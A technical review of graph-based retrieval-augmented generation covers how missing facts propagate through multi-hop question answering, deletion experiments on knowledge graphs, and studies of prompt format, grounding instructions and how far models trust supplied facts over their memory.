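Of the resources these systems use, prompt tokens vary the most, and published figures don't always agree. For questions about novels, Xiang and colleagues list an average of 879 tokens for plain retrieval, 1,008 for HippoRAG 2, 100,832 for LightRAG and 331,375 for Microsoft GraphRAG's global mode, which reads all the summaries at one level. But their discussion of the same results puts LightRAG at about 10,000 tokens and the global mode at up to 40,000. Even at the lower figures, those two systems would be much more expensive to run than plain retrieval.

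### Long documents and newer models

Graphs might help more with long documents and conversations than with short Wikipedia passages, because the evidence is further apart. Han and colleagues tested this on LongBench-v2, a set of difficult questions about long texts. HippoRAG 2, a graph system, scored 40.3 percent on questions about several documents, compared with 35.1 percent for plain retrieval. On questions about a single document, plain retrieval led by 37.5 percent to 33.8. These differences may be noise. The multi-document scores are consistent with a sample of 77 questions, which would make HippoRAG 2's lead four questions. HippoRAG 2 also used 221 million tokens in total, compared with 33 million for plain retrieval.

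On LoCoMo, which tests memory of long conversations, HippoRAG 2 scored 52.5 overall and plain retrieval scored 51.1, but the graph system used more than three times as many tokens. *Beyond Linear Context* (2026) reports a larger gain for a 9-billion-parameter model answering questions about long novels. The model scored about 8 percentage points higher when it navigated a graph of the novel than when it was given the text history in order.

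All these tests use answering models that are modest by late-2026 standards. The newest is Qwen3.6-27B, and the NexusRAG results with that model agree in direction with those with GPT-4o-mini. None of the tests compares a graph with a frontier model that reads all the documents. That may now be the most relevant comparison for a folder of 10 to 100 documents, like the ones Wang and colleagues had in mind in 2023, because it would show whether such a collection needs any retrieval.

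## What happens when the graph or the retriever misses a needed fact?

A multi-hop question needs a complete chain of facts, and any step between the documents and the prompt can lose one of them. When researchers delete facts from a graph at random, the answers get only slightly worse, because many questions don't depend on the deleted facts. Deleting the facts closest to the answer has a larger effect. The usual remedy is to keep the original passages beside the triples. In the most direct test, triples alone did worse than plain retrieval, and adding the passages closed about half of that gap.

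### Four places to lose a fact

If a document says that Summit Entertainment distributed *La La Land*, a language model has to turn that sentence into a triple during *extraction*. The model may skip the sentence or write a triple too vague to use, such as (the film, released by, the studio).

The software then has to merge different names for the same thing. If one document uses "Summit Entertainment" and another uses "Summit", the graph may have a separate node for each. Then no path leads from the film to the founder, even though both triples are in the graph. Microsoft GraphRAG is vulnerable to this because it merges only identical names. HippoRAG 2's synonym edges reconnect many such pairs, but they can also link different things with similar names, such as the two George IIs in the question about Princess Augusta's grandmother.

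The software has to *link* each question to a starting point in the graph. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues compared three ways to do this: matching each name in the question to a node, matching the whole question to a node, and matching the whole question to a triple. HippoRAG 2 uses the last, because a triple carries some context that a bare name lacks.

The last risk is *selection*, because the prompt has room for only some of what the search finds. When Zheng and colleagues tested LineageRAG on MuSiQue, its searches found 84.3 percent of the needed passages, but only 76.5 percent remained after a language model picked five for the prompt. The system had therefore found and then discarded about a third of the needed passages that were missing from the prompt.

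Missing facts matter most when the graph supplies the content of the prompt. If the graph is only an index to passages, a missing triple removes one route to a passage, but the software may still find it by another.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a question needs *n* facts, and each one reaches the prompt with probability *p*. If the losses are independent, so that losing one fact makes losing another no more or less likely, the chance that all of them arrive is *p*ⁿ. For four facts with *p* = 0.9:

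0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656

All four facts therefore survive 66 percent of the time. The table shows how quickly the odds fall for longer chains.

| Chance that each fact survives | Two facts | Three facts | Four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% |
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 81% |
| 99% | 98% | 97% | 96% |

To supply all four facts 90 percent of the time, a system would have to deliver each one 97.4 percent of the time. Probabilities also multiply across the four steps above, so a fact with a 90 percent chance of getting through each step has a 66 percent chance of reaching the prompt. Two such facts have only a 43 percent chance of both reaching it.

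Real losses aren't fully independent. If extraction handles a passage badly, it may lose two facts at once. A search that misses the first fact is also likely to miss the second, because it never finds the name of the bridge entity. Clustered losses like these leave more questions with complete evidence than the formula predicts. With four facts per question and an average survival rate of 90 percent, the share of questions with complete evidence could range from 60 percent, if no question loses more than one fact, to 90 percent, if each question keeps all its facts or loses them all.

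LineageRAG's results allow a rough check of whether misses are independent. It split 1,000 MuSiQue questions into 2,182 evidence demands and found a quotation for 85 percent of them. At about 2.2 demands per question, if misses were independent, roughly 71 percent of questions would have a quotation for every demand. The actual figure was 73 percent, so the misses were close to independent. But the check counts quotations rather than facts, and GPT-4o judged that 16 percent of sampled quotations didn't fully support the demand.

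The formula also assumes that the model can't answer a question correctly if even one needed fact is missing. That is too pessimistic when another document repeats the fact, the graph has another path to the answer, or the model learned the fact in training.

### How much does an extracted graph leave out?

Han and colleagues checked how many answers made it into graphs that GPT-4o-mini had extracted from documents. The graphs contained only 65.8 percent of the answer entities for HotpotQA and 65.5 percent for Natural Questions. Even a perfect search of the triples can't find the remaining third.

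They also measured how often the retrieved material contained the wording of the answer. Triples alone contained it for 39.2 percent of HotpotQA questions and 32.2 percent of Natural Questions, compared with 88.6 and 86.7 percent for plain retrieval. This measure matches text while the earlier one counts entities, so the two aren't exactly comparable. Taken at face value, building the graph lost about a third of the answers, and linking and selection lost another 27 to 33 percentage points. These figures cover only the answers, so the share of questions with every needed fact in the graph is probably lower.

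An answer score can't distinguish between these losses, so Xiang and colleagues argue for evaluating the graph, the retrieval and the answer separately. Their measures of graph quality include the number of nodes and edges and the average number of edges per node, but a large, dense graph can score well on these and still lack a fact the question needs.

### Deleting facts on purpose

A more controlled way to study missing facts is to delete facts from a good graph. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this with Freebase and tested three systems in *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness*. RoG trains a model to plan which relations to follow, ToG has a model explore the graph step by step, and G-Retriever selects a compact subgraph.

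The researchers deleted 5, 10 or 20 percent of all triples at random. In a separate test, they found the shortest paths between the entity in the question and the answer, picked one path and deleted one triple from it. The table shows accuracy, which is the average percentage of a question's correct answers that appear in the system's output.

| System and question set | Full graph | 5% deleted | 20% deleted | One path triple deleted | No graph |
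|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG, WebQSP | 76.75 | 75.55 | 72.15 | 65.43 | 50.46 |
| RoG, CWQ | 57.49 | 57.33 | 53.23 | 52.95 | 35.40 |
| ToG, WebQSP | 44.19 | 43.74 | 41.61 | 38.25 | 34.63 |
| ToG, CWQ | 48.94 | 48.78 | 46.14 | 44.56 | 34.39 |
| G-Retriever, WebQSP | 53.43 | 52.33 | 50.88 | 49.36 | 29.72 |
| G-Retriever, CWQ | 35.39 | 34.63 | 33.78 | 33.56 | 14.86 |

Deleting a fifth of the graph lowered scores by only 1.6 to 4.6 points, and every system still did much better than with no graph. The chain formula would predict a larger loss. If each CWQ question needed two facts and RoG fell back to its no-graph score whenever either was missing, a 20 percent deletion would affect 36 percent of the questions and lower the score by about 8 points. The actual loss was 4.3, so the graph probably contained other paths to many of the answers.

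Deleting one triple from a path did more damage, especially on WebQSP, where RoG's score fell by 11.3 points, or 43 percent of what it had gained from the graph. In one example, the question was which country Justin Bieber was born in, and the deleted triple gave his nationality. The graph still contained his birthplace, London in Ontario, and the fact that this London is in Canada. RoG answered "London" and G-Retriever answered "Ontario", so both had found the right area of the graph but not the country.

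### When another route exists

Some of the deleted triples may have had no substitute, in which case no system could have recovered the answer from the graph. In *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the same team tried to rule this out. They used software to find rules in three graphs, such as the rule that people who share a parent are siblings. They then deleted triples that followed from a rule, kept the triples that implied them, and had GPT-4 write questions about the deleted ones. They also replaced entity names with random numbers so that models couldn't answer from memory.

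An ordinary score can hide the resulting failures, because many questions have several correct answers and the deletion affects only one. One system in the test, from *Generate-on-Graph* (2024), normally fills gaps by having a language model write the missing facts from memory. On questions about family relations, it gave at least one correct answer 60 percent of the time with the full graph and 58 percent with the incomplete one. But it found the particular answer whose triple was missing only about 16 percent of the time, down from 58 percent with the full graph. The test identifies entities by number, so the model could not recall facts about them.

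Across the systems and graphs, the search never found the alternative route in about 70 percent of failures. In the other 30 percent, the system retrieved the route but still answered wrongly. Asked about the actor Ian Holm's spouse, for example, one system retrieved a triple naming Penelope Wilton but answered "Marriage". When the researchers supplied the route and the rule directly, GPT-4o answered 90 to 94 percent of the questions correctly. Finding the facts therefore seems to be the larger problem, although a real system wouldn't give the model the rule.

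Some of the alternative routes are also weak evidence. The software accepted rules that held in as few as 30 percent of cases. For a question about the currency of *Annie Hall*'s budget, the route goes from the film to the United States, then to New York, then to the currency of New York's economic output. "US dollars" is a sensible guess, but the triples don't establish it, and a system that gave no answer for that reason would count as failing.

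### Which missing facts do the most damage?

In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested whether the position of a missing fact matters. They took 1,050 questions, each with a small graph of supporting triples, and removed up to 30 percent of the triples in different ways. Random removal lowered the F1 scores of 13 systems by between 1.9 and 12.1 points. Removing the triples closest to the answer lowered them by between 10.3 and 21.3 points, and was the most harmful kind of removal for every system.

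This is partly because removing those triples can remove the answer itself. The models received only the remaining triples, so if none of these mentioned the answer, a model had to rely on its training or guess. Scores also fell more with small graphs, which have fewer alternative routes. For four models that received the triples directly in the prompt, removing those nearest the answer lowered scores by an average of 26.7 points with small graphs and 7.4 with large ones.

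Removing triples around the entity in the question, but keeping any that touched the answer, lowered those four models' scores by at most 3 points. That is much less than one might expect, since the removable triples include the first link in a two-step chain. The removal may often have hit irrelevant triples. The models may also have guessed from the last step alone, a shortcut that Trivedi and colleagues designed MuSiQue to block.

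Deletion tests have given opposite results on whether an incomplete graph is better than none. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, ToG always did better with a damaged graph than with no graph. *Generate-on-Graph* reports that ToG did worse with an incomplete graph than the language model did alone. The deletions in that paper targeted critical triples, which may explain the difference. About 70 percent of ToG's correct answers came straight from the paths it had explored, and fewer than 10 percent combined a path with the model's own knowledge, so it had little else to rely on when triples were missing.

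Liu, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Debate over Mixed-knowledge*, object that random deletion doesn't resemble the irregular gaps in real graphs, so they built a question set from real updates to the world's knowledge. Their criticism seems fair, because real graphs are likely to lack recent events and obscure entities, which are also the things a language model is least likely to know. Tests that delete well-known facts may therefore understate the problem.

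### Does better recall lead to better answers?

If missing facts cause wrong answers, systems that find more of the needed passages should score higher. LineageRAG's evaluation allows this comparison because the systems below all searched the same documents and used GPT-4o-mini to write their answers. HGRAG and PropRAG are two other graph systems. Recall is the share of needed passages that appear among the five in the prompt.

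| System | HotpotQA: recall | F1 | 2WikiMultiHopQA: recall | F1 | MuSiQue: recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retrieval | 93.4 | 73.0 | 75.9 | 60.5 | 68.3 | 46.2 |
| HGRAG | 95.5 | 73.9 | 81.0 | 63.0 | 70.1 | 48.1 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 95.3 | 72.6 | 89.8 | 69.2 | 73.0 | 49.9 |
| PropRAG | 96.3 | 74.0 | 93.0 | 69.0 | 73.2 | 49.7 |
| LineageRAG | 98.2 | 75.3 | 94.0 | 77.9 | 76.5 | 55.8 |

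Among the first four systems, F1 mostly rises with recall. On average, F1 is about half a point higher for each additional point of recall. The link is clearest on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where recall varies the most. It almost disappears on HotpotQA, where HippoRAG 2 has slightly lower F1 than dense retrieval despite higher recall.

F1 can also differ widely between systems with nearly the same recall. A fifth graph system, G-reasoner, found 93.7 percent of the needed passages on 2WikiMultiHopQA, less than one point more than PropRAG, but its F1 was 9 points higher. By contrast, LineageRAG without its quotations scored 50.1 on MuSiQue, almost the same as HippoRAG 2, although its recall was 3.5 points higher.

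Average recall doesn't show how many questions had all their evidence retrieved. If 100 questions need two passages each, a recall of 80 percent could mean that 80 questions have both passages and 20 have neither, or that 60 have both and 40 have only one.

*Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* compares accuracy with complete and incomplete evidence. On bridge questions from HotpotQA, the baseline system without a graph was correct 97.7 percent of the time when the prompt contained all the needed evidence and 34.6 percent of the time when some was missing, presumably with help from the models' memory. On multi-hop questions about PubLayNet, a collection of document pages, the figures were 56.5 percent and zero. Missing evidence may not explain the whole gap, since questions with hard-to-find evidence could also be harder in other ways.

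Some passages also matter more than others. Li and colleagues point out that only one document in their test sets contains the final answer, so a system can find every intermediate clue and still fail. They therefore measure how often a system finds that document, as well as ordinary recall. The *MissDiag* results support this choice, since losing the facts nearest the answer did the most harm.

### Keeping the passages beside the triples

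The simplest protection against a bad extraction is to give the model the text that the triples came from. If extraction missed the distributor of *La La Land* but recorded its director, a search could still retrieve the passage through the director's triple, and the model could read the distributor's name there. Han and colleagues tested the same graph system with and without the source text:

| What went into the prompt | HotpotQA: answer present | F1 | Natural Questions: answer present | F1 |
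|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples only | 39.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 | 34.3 |
| Triples and their source text | 69.8 | 42.6 | 61.5 | 50.3 |
| Plain retrieval | 88.6 | 60.0 | 86.7 | 64.8 |

Adding the text raised F1 by 17.6 points on HotpotQA and 16.0 on Natural Questions, closing about half the gap to plain retrieval. On HotpotQA, the answer now appeared for 69.8 percent of questions, although only 65.8 percent of answer entities were in the graph, so the text seems to have supplied some answers that extraction had missed. The benefit was smaller on MultiHop-RAG, the set of questions about news articles, where accuracy rose from 41.2 to 48.5 percent, compared with 67.0 percent for plain retrieval.

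The remedy is only partial because this system retrieves text through triples. It can't retrieve a passage that produced no triple matching the question, even if the passage clearly states the answer. HippoRAG 2 avoids this by making every passage a starting point for its search and by using dense retrieval when its filter leaves no triples. In the same study, it slightly outscored plain retrieval on HotpotQA. It also differs from the simpler system in other ways, so its treatment of passages may not explain the whole improvement.

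Another approach is to repair the graph when a question exposes a gap. The system in *Generate-on-Graph* asks a language model for the missing fact, which works only if the model knows it. The system in *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) instead looks for the fact in the full text of 6,040 Wikipedia entries. This gives users a source to check, which a fact from the model's memory lacks even when it is correct.

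## Which parts of a graph prompt change the answer?

A system that puts graph facts in the prompt has to choose which triples to include, how many, in what order and format, and what to tell the model to do with them. In a large study of these choices, the answers depended mostly on whether the prompt contained the answer path. Adding irrelevant triples or changing the order made no measurable difference, and the format mattered mainly for the simplest questions. A *grounding instruction*, a sentence telling the model to answer only from the supplied facts, had a very large effect when the prompt contained no facts. Its effect when the prompt contains the right facts is still unclear.

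*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) reports 16 experiments and 30,841 trials. Canedo also retracts the paper's earlier finding that graph facts make answers to harder questions worse. The error behind that finding is easy to make in any test of this kind.

### One fact in four formats

Canedo tested seven formats. Here is one fact about a South Korean university in four of them:

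- Prose: `Sungkyunkwan University location Suwon.`
- Table row: `Sungkyunkwan University | location | Suwon`
- Turtle: `wd:Q41085 rdfs:label "Sungkyunkwan University" ; wdt:P276 wd:Q20714 . # Suwon`
- JSON-LD: `{"@id": "wd:Q41085", "rdfs:label": "Sungkyunkwan University", "wdt:P276": {"@id": "wd:Q20714", "rdfs:label": "Suwon"}}`

The "prose" version is a triple without its brackets. Turtle and JSON-LD are standard formats for exchanging graph data between programs, and the versions here use Wikidata's codes. Q41085 is the university, Q20714 is Suwon, and P276 is the relation "location". Neither the Turtle nor the JSON-LD version contains the word "location". The Turtle line ends with a comment, which other software ignores but a language model can read.

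The other three formats are N-Triples and RDF/XML, which are also used for data exchange, and Cypher, a language for graph databases. Fifty triples take an average of 644 tokens as prose but 2,383 as N-Triples.

### How the experiments worked

Canedo used 125 questions about Wikidata facts, 82 from LC-QuAD 2.0 and 43 from QALD-10. Each question comes with a *gold query*, a database query that retrieves the correct answer. The triples this query passes through are the answer path. Software then added other real triples about nearby entities, for a total of about 50 per question. The experiments had no retriever, so they test how models use the facts they are given, not how well a system finds them.

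The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most experiments used one of two prompts. The *strict prompt* contains the grounding instruction and specifies a line starting with "Answer:", followed by the supporting triples. The *permissive prompt* lets the model combine the supplied facts with its own knowledge and specifies no output format. Scores are F1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a difference of 0.01 equals one point in the earlier tables.

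Every comparison between easy and hard questions is also a comparison between two question sets, because all the one- and two-hop questions come from LC-QuAD and all the deeper ones come from QALD. The subgraph contained every correct answer for 76 of the 82 LC-QuAD questions but for only 16 of the 43 QALD questions. An apparent effect of hop count could therefore come from other differences between the sets.

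### Do irrelevant facts do any harm?

Canedo kept the answer path in the prompt and replaced some or all of the other triples with the same number from another question's subgraph. Replacing every triple off the path changed F1 by +0.003, with a 95 percent interval from −0.019 to +0.031. The models' memory doesn't seem to explain this result, because on the 48 questions they could not answer at all without a graph, the change was +0.015, also within the noise.

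Canedo describes this as a fall in precision from 100 to 51 percent and concludes that precision doesn't matter in this range. But that measure counts any triple from the question's own subgraph as relevant. If precision is the share of triples needed to answer the question, it didn't change, because the experiment replaced only unneeded triples. The experiment shows that unrelated triples are no worse than related but unneeded ones. They could even be easier to ignore, since a triple about another university in Suwon is more likely to mislead the model than one about a football club.

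Changing the number of triples is a better test of precision. On 77 questions, F1 was 0.752 with only the answer path, 0.737 with 25 triples and 0.730 with 50. In a separate experiment with all 125 questions, going from 50 triples to 200 raised F1 by 0.007. None of these differences could be distinguished from chance.

In the size experiment, removing irrelevant facts showed no harmful effect when Canedo compared the same 77 questions at every size. The initial scores were 0.591 for the path alone, 0.737 for 25 triples and 0.649 for 50, which made removing those facts look seriously harmful. But the software had skipped some questions at some sizes, leaving the 25-triple group with easier ones.

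These prompts were also unusually rich in useful facts. On average, 23 of the 50 triples were on the answer path, probably because many questions have several correct answers and each needs its own triples. Even with everything else replaced, about half of the prompt was still on topic. At 200 triples, roughly one in nine was on the path. A real retriever might return 50 triples of which only one is needed, a case these results don't cover. The replacement experiment also used only four of the six models.

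Irrelevant facts slightly affected the evidence that models cited. *Citation faithfulness*, the share of cited triples that match a triple in the supplied subgraph, fell from 0.914 to 0.888 as unrelated triples replaced the others. Canedo attributes the drop to models citing irrelevant triples more often. But under the paper's definition, an irrelevant triple counts as faithful if it was in the prompt, so the cause of the drop isn't clear.

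### What if the answer path is missing?

Next, Canedo gave the models a subgraph that belonged to a different question. The table shows the F1 scores.

| What the prompt contained | Strict prompt | Permissive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct subgraph | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Another question's subgraph | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| No facts | 0.035 | Not tested |

The strict prompt scored 0.005 mostly because models declined to answer, as the instruction implies they should. With the permissive prompt, models still got some answers right, but from memory. F1 with the wrong subgraph was 0.551 on questions that a model could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on questions that it couldn't. A company that builds a graph of private records can therefore expect almost no correct answers when the search returns the wrong subgraph.

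A wrong subgraph might also stop a model from using what it knows. When the prompt gave no facts and simply asked the model to answer from its own knowledge, the average score was 0.299, which is 0.068 higher than with the wrong subgraph. But the two prompts were worded differently, which could explain some or all of the gap. The effect also varied by model. With the wrong subgraph, GPT-5 rose from 0.334 to 0.387 and GPT-5 Mini from 0.282 to 0.356, while Claude Haiku scored only 0.027. The triples in this test were off topic, and plausible triples that contradict the truth would be a harder test.

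Canedo tested only prompts with the complete answer path or none of it, so the study doesn't measure how quickly answers get worse as facts go missing. In *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought*, Dai, Hua and colleagues (2024) deleted random nodes from subgraphs for LC-QuAD 2.0 questions. ChatGPT's exact-match score fell from 50.6 percent to 40.8 percent with half the nodes gone, and to 19.2 percent with 90 percent gone. This suggests a gradual decline at first, although the deletions removed both needed and irrelevant nodes.

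### Does the order matter?

Placing the answer path's triples together at the start of the prompt changed F1 by only 0.006 compared with shuffling all the triples. Some formats regroup the triples, which partly undoes the chosen order. Prose keeps the order, and in that format the path-first version scored 0.003 lower than the shuffled one. Order also made no difference with 200 triples, where a scattered path might be harder to follow.

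Dai and colleagues had found that the effect of order varied by model. On their two larger question sets, sorting triples from most to least relevant to the question raised the scores of Vicuna, a small open model from 2023, by 2 to 5 points, but lowered ChatGPT's by 1 to 2 points. Order may matter mainly for older and smaller models, though the two studies also ordered triples differently.

Splitting up the facts did more harm than shuffling them. Canedo broke each multi-hop question into steps and gave the model only the correct triples for each step, plus its answer to the previous one. This scored 0.520, compared with 0.578 when the model was given all the facts at once. An early mistake can affect every later step, and the model no longer has the other facts to correct it. Systems such as Graph-R1 also work in steps, but they let the model choose what to look up next.

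Telling models to think step by step also lowered F1, by 0.02 to 0.04 on questions with two to four hops.

### Formats and the names of relations

Averaged over all questions, five of the seven formats scored between 0.580 and 0.589. The other two, JSON-LD and RDF/XML, scored 0.503 and 0.495. Almost all of this difference came from easy questions. The gap between the best and worst format was 0.234 at one hop and 0.036 at three hops. The gap was more than twice as large for the three smaller models as for the three larger ones.

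Canedo points to the names of the relations to explain the result. JSON-LD and RDF/XML gave only codes such as P276, while the other formats are supposed to have included a readable name. Without the name, it is harder for a model to match P276 to a question about location. Among the five formats listed as having names, the one-hop gap was only 0.021. Length doesn't explain the result, since N-Triples was the longest format and did well.

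The paper's printed Turtle example doesn't fit this explanation. Like the RDF/XML example, it contains relation codes without names, yet Turtle had the highest score. Perhaps the real prompts included names that the printed example leaves out. If they didn't, something else must explain why RDF/XML did so much worse. Adding readable names is still easy and sensible, but only comparing the same format with and without names could show how much they help, and Canedo didn't run that test.

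Pashby (2026), in *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, ran a similar test with family relationships. In one version of each puzzle, the prompt stated that Ben is a parent of Eric. In the other, it defined "nuk" as the parent relation and stated "nuk(Ben, Eric)". Four models answered 500 puzzles in both versions without writing out any reasoning. Every model was more accurate with ordinary words, by 5.4 to 35.6 percentage points. So even a clearly defined code can be harder to use than a familiar word, although the versions also differed in length and sometimes in the order of the facts. When the models could use up to 512 tokens to reason before answering, the gap shrank to less than 1.5 points.

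These puzzles need several facts combined, so relation names can matter beyond one hop. The gap between formats at three hops may be small simply because the subgraph often lacked some of the correct answers, which no format can fix. Of the 23 three-hop questions that Canedo could check, only 11 had every correct answer in the subgraph.

Earlier studies found much larger effects of format, but on different tasks. Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi (2023), in *Talk like a Graph*, described artificial graphs in nine ways and asked Google's PaLM models about the graphs' structure. The gap between the best and worst description ranged from 4.8 to 61.8 points, depending on the task and prompt. The gap was largest when the model had to count a node's connections. It was right 75.2 percent of the time when the text listed each node's neighbors together, and 13.4 percent when the text described the graph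 as a social network. Grouping the neighbors makes them much easier to count, but it helps less with an ordinary factual question, where the answer may be in a single triple.

*KG-LLM-Bench* (Markowitz, Galiya and colleagues, 2025) also found that the effect of a graph's format depends on the task, this time with real Wikidata facts. Across seven models and five tasks, including counting and finding paths, models averaged 42 percent with plain JSON, 41 with a simple list of triples, 35 with Turtle and 34 with JSON-LD. The Turtle and JSON-LD versions defined each relation's name once and then referred to it by a code. They were also very long. JSON-LD used about 13,500 tokens, compared with 2,600 for the list. Yet when the task was to find the shortest path between two entities, Amazon's Nova Pro scored 50 percent with Turtle, 42 with JSON-LD and at most 17 with any other format.

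There may be no single best format for all models. *LLM-KG-Bench 3.0* (Meyer, Frey and colleagues, 2025) compared Turtle with JSON-LD on more than 30 models. Some did better with Turtle and others with JSON-LD, but the better format often changed with the task, and many comparisons showed no clear difference.

### Are triples easier to read than ordinary text?

Canedo didn't test fluent writing, but Dai and colleagues compared shuffled triples with the Wikipedia passages they came from. GPT-4 answered 75.5 percent of one-hop questions correctly from the triples and 59.2 percent from the passages. On three-hop questions, the scores were 25.3 and 17.7 percent. The other four models also did better with triples than with the original text, whether that was Wikipedia passages or biomedical abstracts.

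The test favored triples because the researchers generated the questions from triples that people had checked by hand. The list therefore contained every fact the model needed and left out most of the surrounding text. When Han and colleagues used triples that software had extracted, the answers were much worse than with plain retrieval, because the graph was missing many of the facts. A short list of triples seems easier for a model to use than prose, but only if the list is complete.

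The format can also affect citations and answers differently. In Canedo's tests, Turtle had the highest F1 but the lowest citation faithfulness, at 0.796, compared with about 0.90 for prose and table rows. Some of these differences can come from the scoring. Cypher first scored 0.686 because the software didn't recognize citations written in Cypher's own notation. After a correction, it scored 0.839.

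Asking models to list their evidence before answering raised faithfulness by 0.028 but lowered F1 by 0.021. Developers of a system that shows its sources to users should therefore evaluate the citations separately from the answers.

### The grounding instruction when there are no facts

Canedo also replaced the facts in the strict prompt with a note that none were available, and the average F1 was 0.035. It was 0.299 with a different prompt that asked the models to answer as well as they could. The models knew many of the answers but followed the strict prompt's instruction not to use them. Rewording that instruction gave a similar F1 of 0.019.

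This gap of 0.264 is the largest effect that Canedo attributes to the instruction, but it doesn't measure the instruction alone. The paper's summary attributes the 0.299 to the permissive prompt, but according to later sections it came from a third prompt, which also dropped the strict prompt's required answer format. The direction of the effect is hardly in doubt, though, since a model that obeys the instruction has nothing to answer from.

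In a smaller experiment, a model also followed the prompt when the facts in it were useless. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model three true but irrelevant passages. The prompt told the model to answer only from the context and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". The model declined to answer in all 147 runs. When it was given no passages and allowed to use its own knowledge, it was right 83.7 percent of the time.

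Since an ordinary score counts declining as a failure, researchers may blame the graph for an effect of the prompt.

### How unequal prompts produced a false finding

Canedo made exactly this mistake in an early comparison. Each step seems reasonable:

1. Give the models the subgraph with the strict prompt, to make sure they use it.
2. Remove the facts to create a comparison without a graph. The instruction to use only the supplied facts now makes no sense, so remove that too and ask for the best answer the model can give.
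3. Subtract the score without the graph from the score with it.

The result was positive for questions with one or two hops but negative for harder ones with three hops (−0.082) or four (−0.338). Writing the graph out as text seemed to interfere with longer reasoning. The table shows what was missing. The middle row's values for one to three hops are derived from differences the paper reports.

| Prompt | One hop | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
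|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, with subgraph | 0.823 | 0.567 | 0.311 | 0.208 |
| Plain request, no facts | 0.172 | 0.307 | 0.393 | 0.545 |
| Strict, no facts | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.044 | 0.061 |

The original comparison subtracted the middle row from the top one. That changes both the facts and the instruction. The bottom row makes it possible to separate the two effects, here for four hops:

0.208 − 0.545 = (0.208 − 0.061) + (0.061 − 0.545) = 0.147 − 0.484 = −0.337

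The +0.147 is the effect of adding the subgraph while the strict prompt stays the same. The −0.484 is the effect of switching from the plain prompt to the strict one when there are no facts. The second effect is much larger, so the total is negative even though the graph helped. (The paper's −0.338 differs only by rounding.)

The table also shows why the error appeared only on harder questions. The models already knew more of the answers to the three- and four-hop questions, which come from QALD, so forbidding them to use that knowledge hurt their performance more.

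When both conditions used the strict prompt, adding the subgraph raised F1 by 0.809 at one hop, 0.521 at two and 0.268 at three. Canedo therefore retracted the finding. The four-hop gain of 0.147 could easily be chance, because it comes from only 12 questions and the average gain falls to 0.028 without the two largest gains.

Despite the retraction, a graph may still hurt in some cases. On the four-hop questions, models scored 0.425 with the subgraph and the permissive prompt, compared with 0.545 with no facts and the plain prompt. This comparison has a milder form of the same flaw, because the prompts also differ. The subgraphs were also often poor. For a question about where the poet Alexander Pope is buried, the subgraph contained facts about Alexander von Humboldt and the racing driver Jenson Button. A bad subgraph may well distract a model that already knows the answer, but settling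 this would require testing the permissive prompt with no facts.

Fasolino's results contain a similar mismatch. The model was right 77.6 percent of the time with properly retrieved passages, 6 points lower than without passages. But the prompt let it use its own knowledge only when it had no passages. In one example, the model knew that Colin Kaepernick played for the San Francisco 49ers, but replied "Not enough information" when the passages didn't mention this. Fasolino acknowledges that the prompts don't match. Because both the text and the instruction changed, the lower score doesn't show that the text alone made the model worse.

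### What does the instruction cost when the facts are right?

To test which parts of a graph prompt change the answer, Canedo gave the models the correct subgraph with each of the two main prompts. The test failed because of how the software read the answers.

The strict prompt requires a line beginning with "Answer:", and the scoring software looks for that line. The permissive prompt doesn't specify a format, so models usually replied in ordinary sentences. When the software couldn't find the line, it used a backup method to search the text for an answer. The backup method found 76 answers, all in responses to the permissive prompt.

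The strict prompt scored 0.045 lower than the permissive one with the backup on and 0.039 higher with it off. Both differences were statistically significant, even though they came from the same answers. More trials wouldn't help because the problem is in the scoring, so Canedo doesn't give an estimate.

A fair test would need both prompts to ask for the same answer format, and software that reads both sets of answers equally well. It would also have to vary the request for evidence separately, since asking for evidence can change the answers by itself. The design in *RAG-Stress* (2026) meets the first requirement. It changes only the clause about which source to trust, so the facts and output format stay the same. The strict version of that clause tells the model to prioritize the documents even when they seem wrong. That is weaker than forbidding the use of any other knowledge, so measuring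 any loss in performance from a full grounding instruction would still need a separate test.

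## Does a model trust graph facts more than text or its own memory?

Models tend to repeat a fact supplied in the prompt, even when they could have answered correctly without it. It is less clear whether they follow a triple more readily than a sentence. In a 2026 test of 12 models, false triples hurt performance more than false passages on simple questions, but false passages hurt most models more on multi-hop questions. In a test that matched the content of the two formats more closely, models followed the text over the triples about two-thirds of the time. When graph facts contradict what a model learned in training, it seldom gives the answer it learned, though some models decline to answer instead of repeating the graph's error.

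### What is known about text and memory

In 2021, Longpre and colleagues gave models passages that contradicted their training, and the models often kept the memorized answer, according to *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026). Later models mostly follow the text. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) attributes this partly to the text's coherence and reports that a false paragraph with persuasive supporting detail almost always overrides the memorized answer.

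Current models follow the text even more strictly, at least in one task. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, wrote short texts about people who share a name with one of 995 public figures. Some texts gave details that didn't match the public figure, describing, for example, a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna recognized at least 93 percent of the names, but when the text contradicted what they remembered, they never gave the remembered occupation, age or country. This conflict is fairly easy to resolve because a plumber could share a singer's name, so the model can accept the text without rejecting anything it knows.

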